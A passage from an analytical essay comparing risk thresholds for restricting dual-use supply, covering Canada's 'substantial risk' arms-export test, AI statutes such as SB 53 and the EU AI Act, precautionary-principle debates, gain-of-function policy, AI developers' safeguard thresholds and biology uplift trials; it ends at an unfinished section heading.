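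The statute does not define "substantial risk". The 2020 *Final report* on exports to Saudi Arabia from Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, interprets it as a "direct, present and foreseeable risk" that the specific item would result in a listed harm. The risk must be well grounded in evidence and be more than a possibility, theory or suspicion, but it need not be highly likely. The ministry says that a risk that is more likely than not will meet the standard in most cases.

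Global Affairs Canada's *Inquiry of Ministry*, a 2021 reply to a parliamentary committee, dropped the word "present" and explained "direct" and "foreseeable". A risk is direct if there is a rational connection between the item and a specific harm, so officials must look at who will use the item and for what. A risk is foreseeable if evidence supports it. Dropping "present" could matter for equipment that lasts for decades, because a buyer who is peaceful at the time of sale may not remain so.

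In this definition, the ministry wrote that a probability above 50 per cent will usually be enough, which leaves open whether 40 per cent could ever be enough too. The common summary, "more likely than not", is therefore not quite accurate. The ministry also wrote that a risk need not be "highly likely", but that is compatible with a strict 50 per cent threshold, since a 55 per cent risk is not highly likely. Officials could refuse an export at 40 per cent without departing from the definition, but the ministry doesn't publish the probability estimates that would show whether they do.

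Other official wording is looser still. The Canadian Commercial Corporation, a state-owned company that helps exporters sell to foreign governments, asks exporters about substantial risk in its *Human Rights Due Diligence Questions (Transactional)*. According to the form, such a risk will generally exist where it is more likely than not that the export "could contribute" to a listed harm. An export with a 20 per cent chance of contributing to a massacre could contribute to one, so on a literal reading this test is much closer to the British one. Even the ministry's wording is inconsistent, since one passage of Global Affairs Canada's *Annual Report on Strategic Goods and Technologies* for 2025 describes a substantial risk that items "could be used" for serious violations, and another describes a risk that they "would result in" such violations.

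### Whether severe harm lowers the bar

Canada also uses the phrase "substantial risk" in its rules on sharing information with foreign governments, where the danger is that another state will torture somebody as a result. The ministerial direction to Global Affairs Canada defines the phrase in nearly the same way as the rules for arms exports, with "more likely than not" as the usual standard. Unlike the arms export definition, it adds that a lower probability may be enough in some cases, particularly where the harm would be severe.

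This could mean that severity is irrelevant to arms exports, or only that nobody thought to mention it. The words "in most cases" leave some room for a lower threshold when an export might contribute to genocide. In the Government of Canada's bilingual edition of the statute, the section's French heading is *Risque sérieux*, and in either language a "serious" risk can be one that is well founded or one that has grave consequences. Headings are not part of the enactment, though, so this is weak evidence that severity matters. A sliding scale would make sense in principle, but a minister who wanted to apply one to arms would have to justify it from the word "substantial" alone.

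The ministry has been much clearer about whether benefits can offset the risk. An annex to its Saudi report calls substantial risk "an absolute concept, not a relative one", so the minister must refuse an export once the risk is substantial, even if the good consequences would predictably outweigh the bad.

### The Saudi review

Canada stopped issuing new permits for Saudi Arabia in November 2018, after Saudi officials murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Over the following year, the ministry reviewed every existing permit and kept assessing new applications. It applied the new test to both, although the law did not require this for existing permits.

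UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Saudi Arabia had committed serious violations of humanitarian law in Yemen, largely through airstrikes. Global Affairs Canada accepted this and found a substantial risk in exporting air-to-surface missiles or bombers for that war. The finding blocked no pending sale, because Canada had no permits or applications ready for issuance in that category. The ministry found no substantial risk in the goods Canada did sell, mainly light armoured vehicles and other ground equipment. Saudi Arabia was still the largest buyer of Canadian military goods outside the United States in 2025, with purchases of about 404 million Canadian dollars.

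The ministry's conclusion depended mainly on the requirement that the risk come from the "specific good" in the application. Canada had sold armoured vehicles to Saudi Arabia for over 25 years, and the ministry found no credible evidence that Saudi forces had used them for serious human rights violations. It is reasonable to distinguish a vehicle from a bomb when the known crimes were committed from the air. But the ministry acknowledged that its officials could not directly verify how Saudi forces used Canadian equipment, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring.

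Amnesty International Canada (2021), in a critique written with the disarmament group Project Ploughshares, objects that the review judged past conduct when the treaty requires a judgement about the future. The ministry treated a pattern of repeated violations with similar exports as a "key element" of substantial risk, but a first violation can also be foreseeable. The critique also says the ministry contradicted itself by relaying intelligence that the Saudi army had driven older Canadian-made vehicles into Yemen, then concluding that there was no credible evidence of the coalition using Canadian exports there. These statements can hardly both be true unless the conclusion was only about recent deliveries. The ministry has since partly addressed the first objection by cautioning in its 2021 definition that a lack of evidence of past misuse does not rule out a substantial risk.

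The ministry's treatment of captured weapons is harder to defend. Houthi forces, who were fighting the coalition, had reportedly captured Canadian-made sniper rifles. The ministry called these "battlefield losses" and did not consider them a reason to refuse permits, because nobody had diverted the rifles on purpose. But the statutory test is what an export would result in, and captured rifles can be used for war crimes just as deliberately diverted ones can.

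The ministry also considered benefits, despite the "absolute" test. Undermining peace and security is one of the grounds for blocking a permit, and the ministry decided that Canadian exports did not do this because, overall, they helped Saudi Arabia defend itself and contain Iran. Amnesty International Canada replies that a recipient's contribution to security in one place cannot offset the instability it causes in another. The statute doesn't settle this. The minister can apply a threshold for torture or war crimes without any weighing, but it is hard to see how anyone could judge the overall effect on a region's peace without weighing good effects against bad ones.

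### Byers's objection and the American exemption

In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Michael Byers, a professor of international law at the University of British Columbia, told a parliamentary committee that Canada was applying the wrong test. He argued that the treaty's test is whether the exporter can mitigate the risk, and that the state may not export if mitigation is insufficient. The phrase "substantial risk" does not appear in the treaty.

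Byers is right about the wording, and the difference could affect decisions. Suppose training and inspections would cut the chance of a serious violation from 60 per cent to 30. The export could probably go ahead under the ministry's usual reading, but an exporter who had to eliminate the risk would refuse. However, the treaty doesn't require states to eliminate every risk either, and New Zealand's declaration shows that Canada is not alone in reading "overriding" as "substantial". Byers is more persuasive in arguing that officials interpret the Canadian statute too narrowly, for instance by treating a targeting system as a minor component when it is the core of a weapon.

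Byers also described "a loophole the size of a bus", which is that Canada exempts most military goods bound for the United States from permits, under arrangements that go back to a 1956 agreement on sharing defence production. Complete weapon systems, such as tanks, aircraft and missiles, need permits, but most components do not. Without a permit application, no official applies the substantial-risk test.

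The exemption matters most when goods sent to the United States are then exported elsewhere. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister Anand on flawed report released earlier this week* (2025) describes a "hard line", under which Canada had refused all new permits since January 2024 for goods that could be used in Gaza. This policy goes further than the statute, since "could be used" is a much lower bar than a substantial risk. But Gallagher (2025), in *Situating Bill C-233 within Canada's Arms Control Framework*, points out that it did not apply to goods sent first to the United States. These include components for the F-35 fighter jet, which Israel has used to bomb Gaza. The components need no Canadian permit, so Canada does not assess them, and the American government decides on the finished aircraft under the "actual knowledge" standard.

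Bill C-233, which the opposition MP Jenny Kwan introduced in September 2025, would have ended exemptions for particular countries. It would also have clarified that the rules cover the parts and technology needed to assemble or use arms, according to the summary in openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Export and Import Permits Act*. Gallagher, of Project Ploughshares, argued that the treaty doesn't let a state exempt an entire recipient country, however trusted. Opponents argued that the bill would damage defence cooperation with a close ally. MPs defeated it by 295 votes to 22 on 11 March 2026, before it could reach committee (House of Commons, *Journals No. 94*, 2026).

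### The case for a fixed line

The best argument for a fixed line is that a government weighing the risks of a sale against its benefits often wants the sale. In 2016, when Canadian ministers still had broad discretion, officials asked for approval of permits under a C$14.8 billion contract to supply Saudi Arabia with armoured vehicles. According to Amnesty International Canada, they cited Canada's defence and security interests and the manufacturer's record of never having been denied a permit. When enough considerations are relevant, a government can nearly always find some that favour approval. Under a fixed line, a minister who accepts that the risk is substantial cannot use jobs, alliances or a customer's loyalty to justify approval. According to a witness whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, the words "shall not" later turned the minister's choice into a legal obligation.

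A fixed threshold also gives a court something to review. Judges are reluctant to decide whether an alliance is worth a risk of atrocities, but they can check whether officials addressed the right question with the right evidence. Under the old discretionary law, Canada's Federal Court of Appeal dismissed a challenge in 2018 to the permits for vehicle exports to Saudi Arabia. A year later, the English Court of Appeal ruled that the British government had unlawfully licensed arms for Saudi Arabia without systematically assessing whether the coalition had already broken humanitarian law in Yemen. The court left the licensing decision to the government, which had to stop granting new licences until it had made that assessment. In July 2020, the government concluded that any violations were isolated incidents and resumed licensing.

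A set threshold also helps exporters, who can often tell in advance which sales would be refused. Canadian companies submitted 3,492 applications for military goods in 2025 and withdrew 85 of them, while the government denied 11. Global Affairs Canada explains that companies sometimes withdraw after learning of a political or commercial risk, so some of the threshold's effect doesn't show up in the number of refusals.

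These advantages are smaller in practice, because outsiders can't predict or check a threshold very well if they don't know when officials have applied it. The ministry's list of Canadian denials in 2025 for military and other controlled goods includes seven for firearms bound for countries not approved to receive them. The stated reason for all the others was Canada's "foreign policy and defence interests", which could cover a finding of substantial risk without revealing it. The ministry also redacted part of its explanation of "substantial risk" in the Saudi report.

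A fixed line also leaves officials under pressure to approve sales, but shifts that pressure to the estimate of risk. An official who may not argue that a contract is worth a 55 per cent chance of atrocities can still decide that the chance is 45 per cent. Byers thinks this already happens, and accuses the ministry of reading the law narrowly to balance it against the economic incentive to export. A fixed line is still the better protection, provided that somebody outside the ministry can see the evidence, because they can then check a doubtful estimate of probability in a way they could not check a preference for an ally.

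### What a likelihood test misses

A likelihood test has a more basic fault, even when officials are honest, which is that it ignores how much harm the misuse would do. Every standard in the table would allow supply at the 0.1 per cent risk in the earlier example, at least on any reading of "clear" that lets armies buy weapons, whether the misuse would do 400 units of harm or 5,000.

Under the break-even formula, a supplier who refuses above probability *t* acts as if misuse does (1 − *t*)/*t* times as much harm as legitimate use does good. A threshold of 50 per cent therefore suits a capability whose harm and benefit are equal, and a threshold of 20 per cent suits one whose harm is 4 times the benefit. If the harm is 400 times the benefit, the threshold should be about 0.25 per cent. A supplier who kept a 50 per cent threshold in that case would approve an applicant with a 40 per cent chance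 of misusing the capability. If legitimate use does 1 unit of good and misuse does 400 units of harm, the expected loss from that approval is 160 − 0.6 = 159.4 units.

Defenders of likelihood tests can reply that the tests already account for severity, because lawmakers included only serious violations in the list of harms. This is true, but the same threshold applies to everything on the list, from one unlawful killing to genocide. Defenders can also reply that a licensing officer deals with named buyers, not a thousand anonymous ones. Specific evidence against a buyer can raise the probability of misuse from 0.1 per cent to 30 or 60 per cent, and a threshold in that range will separate suspicious buyers from ordinary ones. This defence is good for arms licensing but much weaker for published methods and model weights, because their supplier never sees the recipients and so never has evidence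 against any one of them.

The result also depends on whether the supplier assesses each recipient or the release as a whole. If exactly one of 1,000 recipients is a misuser, each recipient carries a risk of 0.1 per cent, but a release to all of them is certain to result in misuse. A law that forbade any release likely to result in misuse would therefore forbid this one, while a law that applied the same test to each recipient would allow it. The size of the harm would not affect either result.

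### Risk wording in AI statutes

AI legislation has borrowed some of this vocabulary, but mostly for another purpose.

| Law | Risk wording | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm | Would have forbidden it |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Would have forbidden it |
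| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe | Requires disclosure |
| RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Requires disclosure |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk" | Requires assessment and mitigation; regulators can restrict or recall a model |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, including its deployment, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Canadian definition of substantial risk also uses "foreseeable", and neither "material" nor "substantial" has a numerical threshold. But a Canadian minister who finds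 a substantial risk must refuse the permit, whereas a developer that finds a catastrophic risk under SB 53 may release the model after describing how it assesses and manages such risks.

The duties before release are mainly to publish information. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of those risks and any involvement of outside evaluators. New York's amended law requires much the same.

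The original New York bill would have gone further by prohibiting large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and the amendments removed the prohibition. Even the original bill did not set a likelihood of misuse above which deployment was forbidden. In American law, whether a risk is unreasonable usually depends on how likely and severe the harm is, and how burdensome it would be to avoid. Both state bills that would have forbidden releases were therefore closer to weighing risk against benefit than to Canada's test.

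The EU's AI Act doesn't require a licence before release either. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as those to public health or security. The European Commission can require further mitigation if its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall is much less useful once people have downloaded the weights.

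SB 53 can still stop a release indirectly, because large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework rules out releasing models above a certain capability level, the company would break California law by releasing one. But the company chooses that level itself, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

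## Restricting supply before misuse is shown to be likely: precautionary thresholds

A likelihood test lets a supplier go ahead until somebody shows that misuse is probable enough. A precautionary rule requires less evidence when the possible harm is grave. The supplier must restrict the capability if misuse is a credible possibility, even if nobody can yet say how probable it is. The idea comes mainly from environmental and health policy, where regulators had often waited too long for proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which regulators tolerated until scientists had proved its link to lung disease, when much of the damage was already done.

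### Weak and strong versions

A precautionary rule specifies how grave the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what restriction follows. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three as adjustable, so one principle can have many versions. Three international statements show how much these versions differ.

| Statement | How grave a harm | How much evidence | What follows |
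|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Something short of full scientific certainty | Governments may not cite uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links still unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
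| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Adverse effects on nature | Nobody fully understands the potential effects | The activity should not proceed |

The Rio version is weak because it only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Under it, a DNA company should not wait for proof that terrorists are placing orders before it acts, but the rule doesn't specify whether to screen, ration or refuse orders. Under the World Charter's much stronger version, a supplier would have to withhold nearly all new capabilities, because it never fully understands what they will lead to.

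The asbestos case suggests that some governments demanded near certainty before taking precautions, although critics call the weak version trivial because no sensible person demands complete certainty. Steel adds that even a weak version requires officials to avoid methods that fail to produce a decision when the science is uncertain. The break-even formula can fail in this way when the supplier has only a rough estimate of the rate of misuse, and under the Rio version that is no reason to keep supplying as before.

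Many strong versions of the precautionary principle also shift the burden of proof to the supplier. Sachs defends this in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* because it makes firms research the risks of their products before anyone is harmed. The supplier need only show that a product meets an agreed safety standard, not that it is perfectly safe. The shift is important for dual-use capabilities because the laboratory that trained a model or altered a virus usually knows the most about it. A supplier that hasn't studied the risks is protected under an "actual knowledge" standard but is at a disadvantage when it has to prove safety.

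### Maximin and the 1,000 applicants

Philosophers have often tried to make precaution precise by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example, one applicant in 1,000 would misuse the capability and do 400 units of harm, while each of the others would do 1 unit of good. A supplier who applies maximin to each applicant separately refuses them all, because any of them might be the misuser. The supplier would still refuse them all if only one in a million were a misuser, or if a check caught nine misusers out of ten, because the worst outcome would still be that a misuser gets through.

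The result can change if the supplier considers all 1,000 applicants together. If it knows that exactly one is a misuser, supplying them all is certain to produce a surplus of 599 units, compared with zero for refusing, so maximin recommends supply. If it can't rule out three misusers, the worst outcome of supplying is a loss of 203 units, and maximin recommends refusal again. Maximin needs some limits because its recommendation depends so much on how the supplier groups its decisions.

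In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limits, borrowed from John Rawls's work on justice. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, precaution should follow maximin only if four conditions hold:

1. The decision-maker has no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very insecure ones.
2. It cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
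4. The outcomes are realistic.

Only the fourth condition clearly holds in the example. The supplier knows the exact rate of misuse. Refusing everyone gives up 999 units of benefit, which is a large loss if the units are lives saved by medical research. The 400 units of harm are serious, but the example assumes that 400 legitimate uses could offset them. Under maximin the supplier would refuse everyone, but Gardiner's principle gives no reason to follow maximin here.

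All four conditions could hold if a researcher wanted to publish complete instructions for making a virus that could kill millions of people. Nobody can estimate how many readers would try to make the virus, and legitimate readers could do nearly all their work from a version without the method. Refusal would then hinder little legitimate work and rule out an intolerable outcome. The biosecurity advisers who first wanted to withhold the methods in the H5N1 bird flu papers reasoned this way. Flu researchers replied that the details would help them monitor outbreaks, in effect denying the second condition.

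Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions pick out the easy cases. If misuse would do 10 million units of harm and legitimate use 1 unit of good, the break-even probability is about one in 10 million. A supplier who has no idea of the true rate can hardly be confident that it is lower than that, so expected value and minimax regret will often favour refusal too. The conditions are no help once refusing means giving up large benefits. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) makes a similar point about climate policy. Rawls could stipulate two well-defined options, one of them safe, because he was designing a thought experiment, but real precautions are often ill-defined and may carry catastrophic risks of their own.

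The fourth condition also reintroduces likelihood. As Hopster argues, precaution shouldn't respond to every imaginable catastrophe, so a scenario must first meet some minimum standard of plausibility. A precautionary threshold therefore still requires evidence, but much less than a likelihood test does.

### Sunstein's objection that refusal carries risks too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. In the bird flu dispute, either publishing the mutations or withholding them could have contributed to an epidemic, so a rule against any action that might contribute to one forbids both.

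Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people look at part of the problem. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, notice vivid dangers more than dull ones, and tend to overlook the side effects of regulation. Suppliers have an extra reason to see only part of the problem. If someone uses a company's product in an attack, investigators may well trace the product to the company, but patients who would have benefited from a method the company withheld will probably never find out.

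One defence of restricting supply is that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Steel rejects this as a defence of regulation, because a government that regulates is acting and so causes any harm that follows. The argument works better for an individual supplier, since a company that declines to sell a pathogen has at most failed to help somebody. It works less well for a government that forbids every company to sell, or for a company that withdraws a service hospitals already depend on.

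Another reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Alan Randall, is that Sunstein has attacked a straw man. Most precautionary principles apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This answers Sunstein's objection in most everyday cases, but not in the case of the flu mutations, where both dangers are severe.

Steel requires precautions to be proportional, in two ways. *Consistency* means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. *Efficiency* means that the decision-maker should choose the less burdensome of the consistent precautions. To apply these requirements, a supplier sets a safety target, then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent results.

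Suppose a laboratory has a method that could make a virus more dangerous but could also speed up work on a vaccine. A rule that forbids any option that might contribute to an epidemic can't guide the laboratory, because it forbids both publishing the method and withholding it. The laboratory could instead require experimental evidence that an option would contribute to an epidemic before forbidding it. The rule then supports withholding if experiments have shown that the method makes the virus spread but not that it helps vaccine work. If experiments have also shown that the vaccine work depends on the method, the rule again forbids both options, and the laboratory needs a better argument or a milder precaution.

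A milder precaution is often more efficient than blanket refusal. In the 1,000-applicant example, refusing everyone gives up 999 units of benefit, while the check described earlier gives up only 99.9 and has a 90 per cent chance of catching the misuser. If the safety target allows up to a 10 per cent chance that the misuser gets through, the check is sufficient and blanket refusal is ruled out as inefficient, but the check would not meet a 5 per cent target.

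This is a convincing answer to the charge of paralysis, but much depends on the target. Someone has to choose between 5 and 10 per cent, and it is hard to see how they could do so without considering what would be given up for the extra safety. Steel's rule therefore still requires some weighing of risk against benefit, but it can move part of that weighing to an earlier stage, before an official has a particular customer and contract to consider.

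### Peterson's incoherence theorem

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Martin Peterson (2006) makes a more abstract objection, that no version of the principle can serve as a reasonable rule for decisions that might have fatal outcomes. He starts from a rule so modest that he thinks every supporter of the principle should accept it. Under this rule, if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and the chance of those outcomes is not negligible, the decision-maker should prefer one if it makes a fatal outcome sufficiently less likely.

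Peterson then proves that this rule contradicts three other requirements, taken together. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets them out informally:

- **Dominance:** if one option does at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, the decision-maker does not prefer the other.
- **Total order:** the decision-maker can rank all the options without contradiction.
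- **The Archimedean condition:** if a good non-fatal outcome becomes less likely relative to a worse non-fatal one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

The precautionary rule conflicts mainly with the Archimedean condition. Suppose a laboratory can offer a model with light or heavy screening. Heavy screening blocks more honest users but makes a deadly attack less likely. Under the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the likelihood of an attack exactly offsets the inconvenience to honest users, making the two options equally good. But if that reduction is large enough to count as sufficient, the precautionary rule prefers heavy screening, which contradicts the claim that the options are equally good.

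Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but disputes the premises on three grounds. First, Peterson assumes that the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, whereas many people think precaution matters most when this is impossible. The people who first approved the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer did not foresee that damage. Second, anyone who believes that no amount of ordinary benefit can offset a catastrophe will reject the Archimedean condition. Third, Peterson's rule compares only the likeliest fatal outcome of each option, so it could rank an option with ten separate fatal outcomes, each with a 4 per cent chance, above an option with one fatal outcome at 5 per cent.

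Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer each objection, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, repeated the objections. Boyer-Kassem seems right that the theorem doesn't refute someone who refuses all trade-offs with catastrophe, but very few suppliers do. A laboratory that releases a model with imperfect safeguards has accepted some extra chance of disaster in return for ordinary benefits, so it can't consistently claim that avoiding disaster always comes first.

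Peterson leaves room for precaution as a guide to what people should believe, or as a constraint on how they decide. Toxicologists use it in roughly this way. After finding a dose that is acceptable for animals, they usually divide it by 100 to set a limit for humans. They use this cautious figure as a working assumption until they have better information, without believing that people are exactly 100 times as sensitive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such assumptions precautionary defaults, and AI developers have adopted something very similar.

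### Precaution in dual-use biology

Frida Kuhlau and three co-authors adapted the precautionary principle to dual-use life science in 2011. In their version, scientists must develop and follow precautionary measures whenever there is serious and credible concern that legitimate biological materials, technology or knowledge threaten human health and security. This duty doesn't require proof that anyone plans to misuse the research. It falls on the scientific community as well as on governments, and it includes looking for information about possible harm.

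Kuhlau's principle calls for "measures", which might mean anything from staff training to withholding a paper. This flexibility answers the complaint that precaution stifles science, but it also leaves the hardest cases unresolved. The advisers who split over the Dutch bird flu paper could all have accepted the principle without settling their disagreement, since they already took the danger seriously, as it requires.

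The United States has taken a blunter precaution with gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible among mammals through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted about half of them.

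The government imposed the pause to gain time to assess the risks and benefits, without claiming that an epidemic was likely. In December 2017, it replaced the pause with the P3CO criteria. Precaution is sensible as a temporary rule while officials work out how to weigh risks and benefits, but this assessment took more than three years, and a pause with no end date can become a ban without anyone deciding to impose one.

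President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 went further, ending federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such research elsewhere, at least until officials had completed a new policy. The order defines this research as work that makes any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible in one of several listed ways and that "could" have significant consequences for society. "Could" is a much lower standard of evidence than "reasonably expect", and the order applies it to many more pathogens. In July 2025, NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis that critics considered harmless.

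Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for revising or replacing the May 2024 policy on risky pathogen research. The order also called for rules on buying synthetic DNA, which the government issued in November 2026. Those rules are easier to defend on efficiency grounds because researchers can still get what they need. Suspending a tuberculosis project stops the useful work along with any danger, so justifying it takes much better evidence that no less disruptive precaution would be enough.

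### AI safeguards when a developer cannot rule out danger

The largest AI developers use precaution mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic's policy set capability thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model needed stronger protection if it reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one, so a lack of evidence of danger was not enough to exempt it.

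Anthropic had been able to make that determination for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. For Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and the announcement that accompanied it, the company had not yet settled the question. It released the model in May 2025 with the stronger protections, known as ASL-3, already in place. The protections included:

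- classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material;
- rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, meaning ways around the safeguards;
- more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from taking the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them.

Anthropic also wanted to practise using these protections before it definitely needed them. It acknowledged that the protections might sometimes block legitimate requests, and it reserved the right to relax them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

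OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines "High" biological capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but treated it as High anyway. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI then used the same reasoning for a version of GPT-5.

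In all these cases the developer released the model. When a developer can't rule out danger, these policies usually require more safeguards rather than barring release. That makes them very different from maximin. A supplier following maximin would not accept safeguards that might fail, but Anthropic accepted them while expecting people to keep finding new jailbreaks. The policies are closer to Steel's proportionality, with a low standard of evidence and a moderate restriction.

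A developer that can't make its safeguards good enough would still have to hold the model back. Under its framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a High model, and for the higher "Critical" level it must also have them during development. The same reasoning is much more restrictive for open weights, because classifiers that run on the developer's servers don't protect a copy on someone else's computer, and users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing. If a model needs such protections, the developer has a strong reason not to publish its weights.

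NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed OpenAI's decision to classify ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, and NTI's *Risky Business* recommends the approach as a model for other developers. But outsiders have to trust the developer about much of what follows, and a promise of safeguards is worth much less if they can't tell whether the developer has kept it. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on an AI safety forum, points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had put in place the security controls its own framework requires at that level.

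By late 2026 the debate had moved to higher thresholds. Anthropic now distinguishes help with known types of chemical and biological weapon from help with novel ones. In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, for known types. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing that month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

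Mowshowitz's doubt matters more under a precautionary rule than under a likelihood test. If capabilities rise gradually, a developer can add safeguards as a model nears a threshold. But if they can jump between one model and the next, the developer can learn little about the next model from a result just below the threshold, and safeguards may take months to build. Preparing them early, as Anthropic did in 2025, is a reasonable response, but it works only if the developer already knows what the next level of safeguards would have to do.

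### What uplift trials can settle

Developers' tests often measure a model's knowledge, but thresholds such as OpenAI's concern what a novice can do with the model. Uplift is the difference a tool makes to someone's ability to do harm, and a direct way to measure it is to give the tool to some people and not others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory.

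Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants used a harmless stand-in and got no technical instruction from staff. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

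The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, which is not a significant difference. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that point.

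Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may instead have made success less likely. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, mistakes that a novice may not be able to recognise.

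A supplier using a likelihood test could reasonably read this as a lack of evidence for restriction. Under a precautionary rule, the supplier must also ask whether the trial would have detected a dangerous effect if there had been one, and often it would not have. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

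The upper end of the pooled estimate is therefore more useful than the null result. If a developer had said in advance that it would relax its safeguards for any uplift below threefold, an upper end of 2.62 would count in favour of doing so. If it had set the limit at twofold, the trial would not be enough to support relaxing them. A developer should set the limit according to the harm at stake and before seeing the data, so that it can't dismiss every result out of caution or carelessly cite any null result as proof of safety.

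Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, so the result is directly relevant to Anthropic's May 2025 decision. It suggests that the model gave novices modest practical help. It doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, because the trial left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into a complete project. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

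Results on computer-based tasks are quite different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The two studies are compatible if models are good at supplying knowledge but much worse at teaching people to handle cells and equipment.

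Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Better software or more practice could close part of that gap without any change to the model. The developer of a hosted model can watch for this and tighten its safeguards. Once the weights are public, a trial on the day of release can't show how much help the same model will give two years later, when people have built better tools around it.

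## Counting only the harm that supply adds: foreign availability and marginal risk

The laboratory trials of uplift compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet. The comparison makes sense because a tool adds little harm if its user could have done the same harm without it. Some governments and AI developers have based a decision rule on this idea.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

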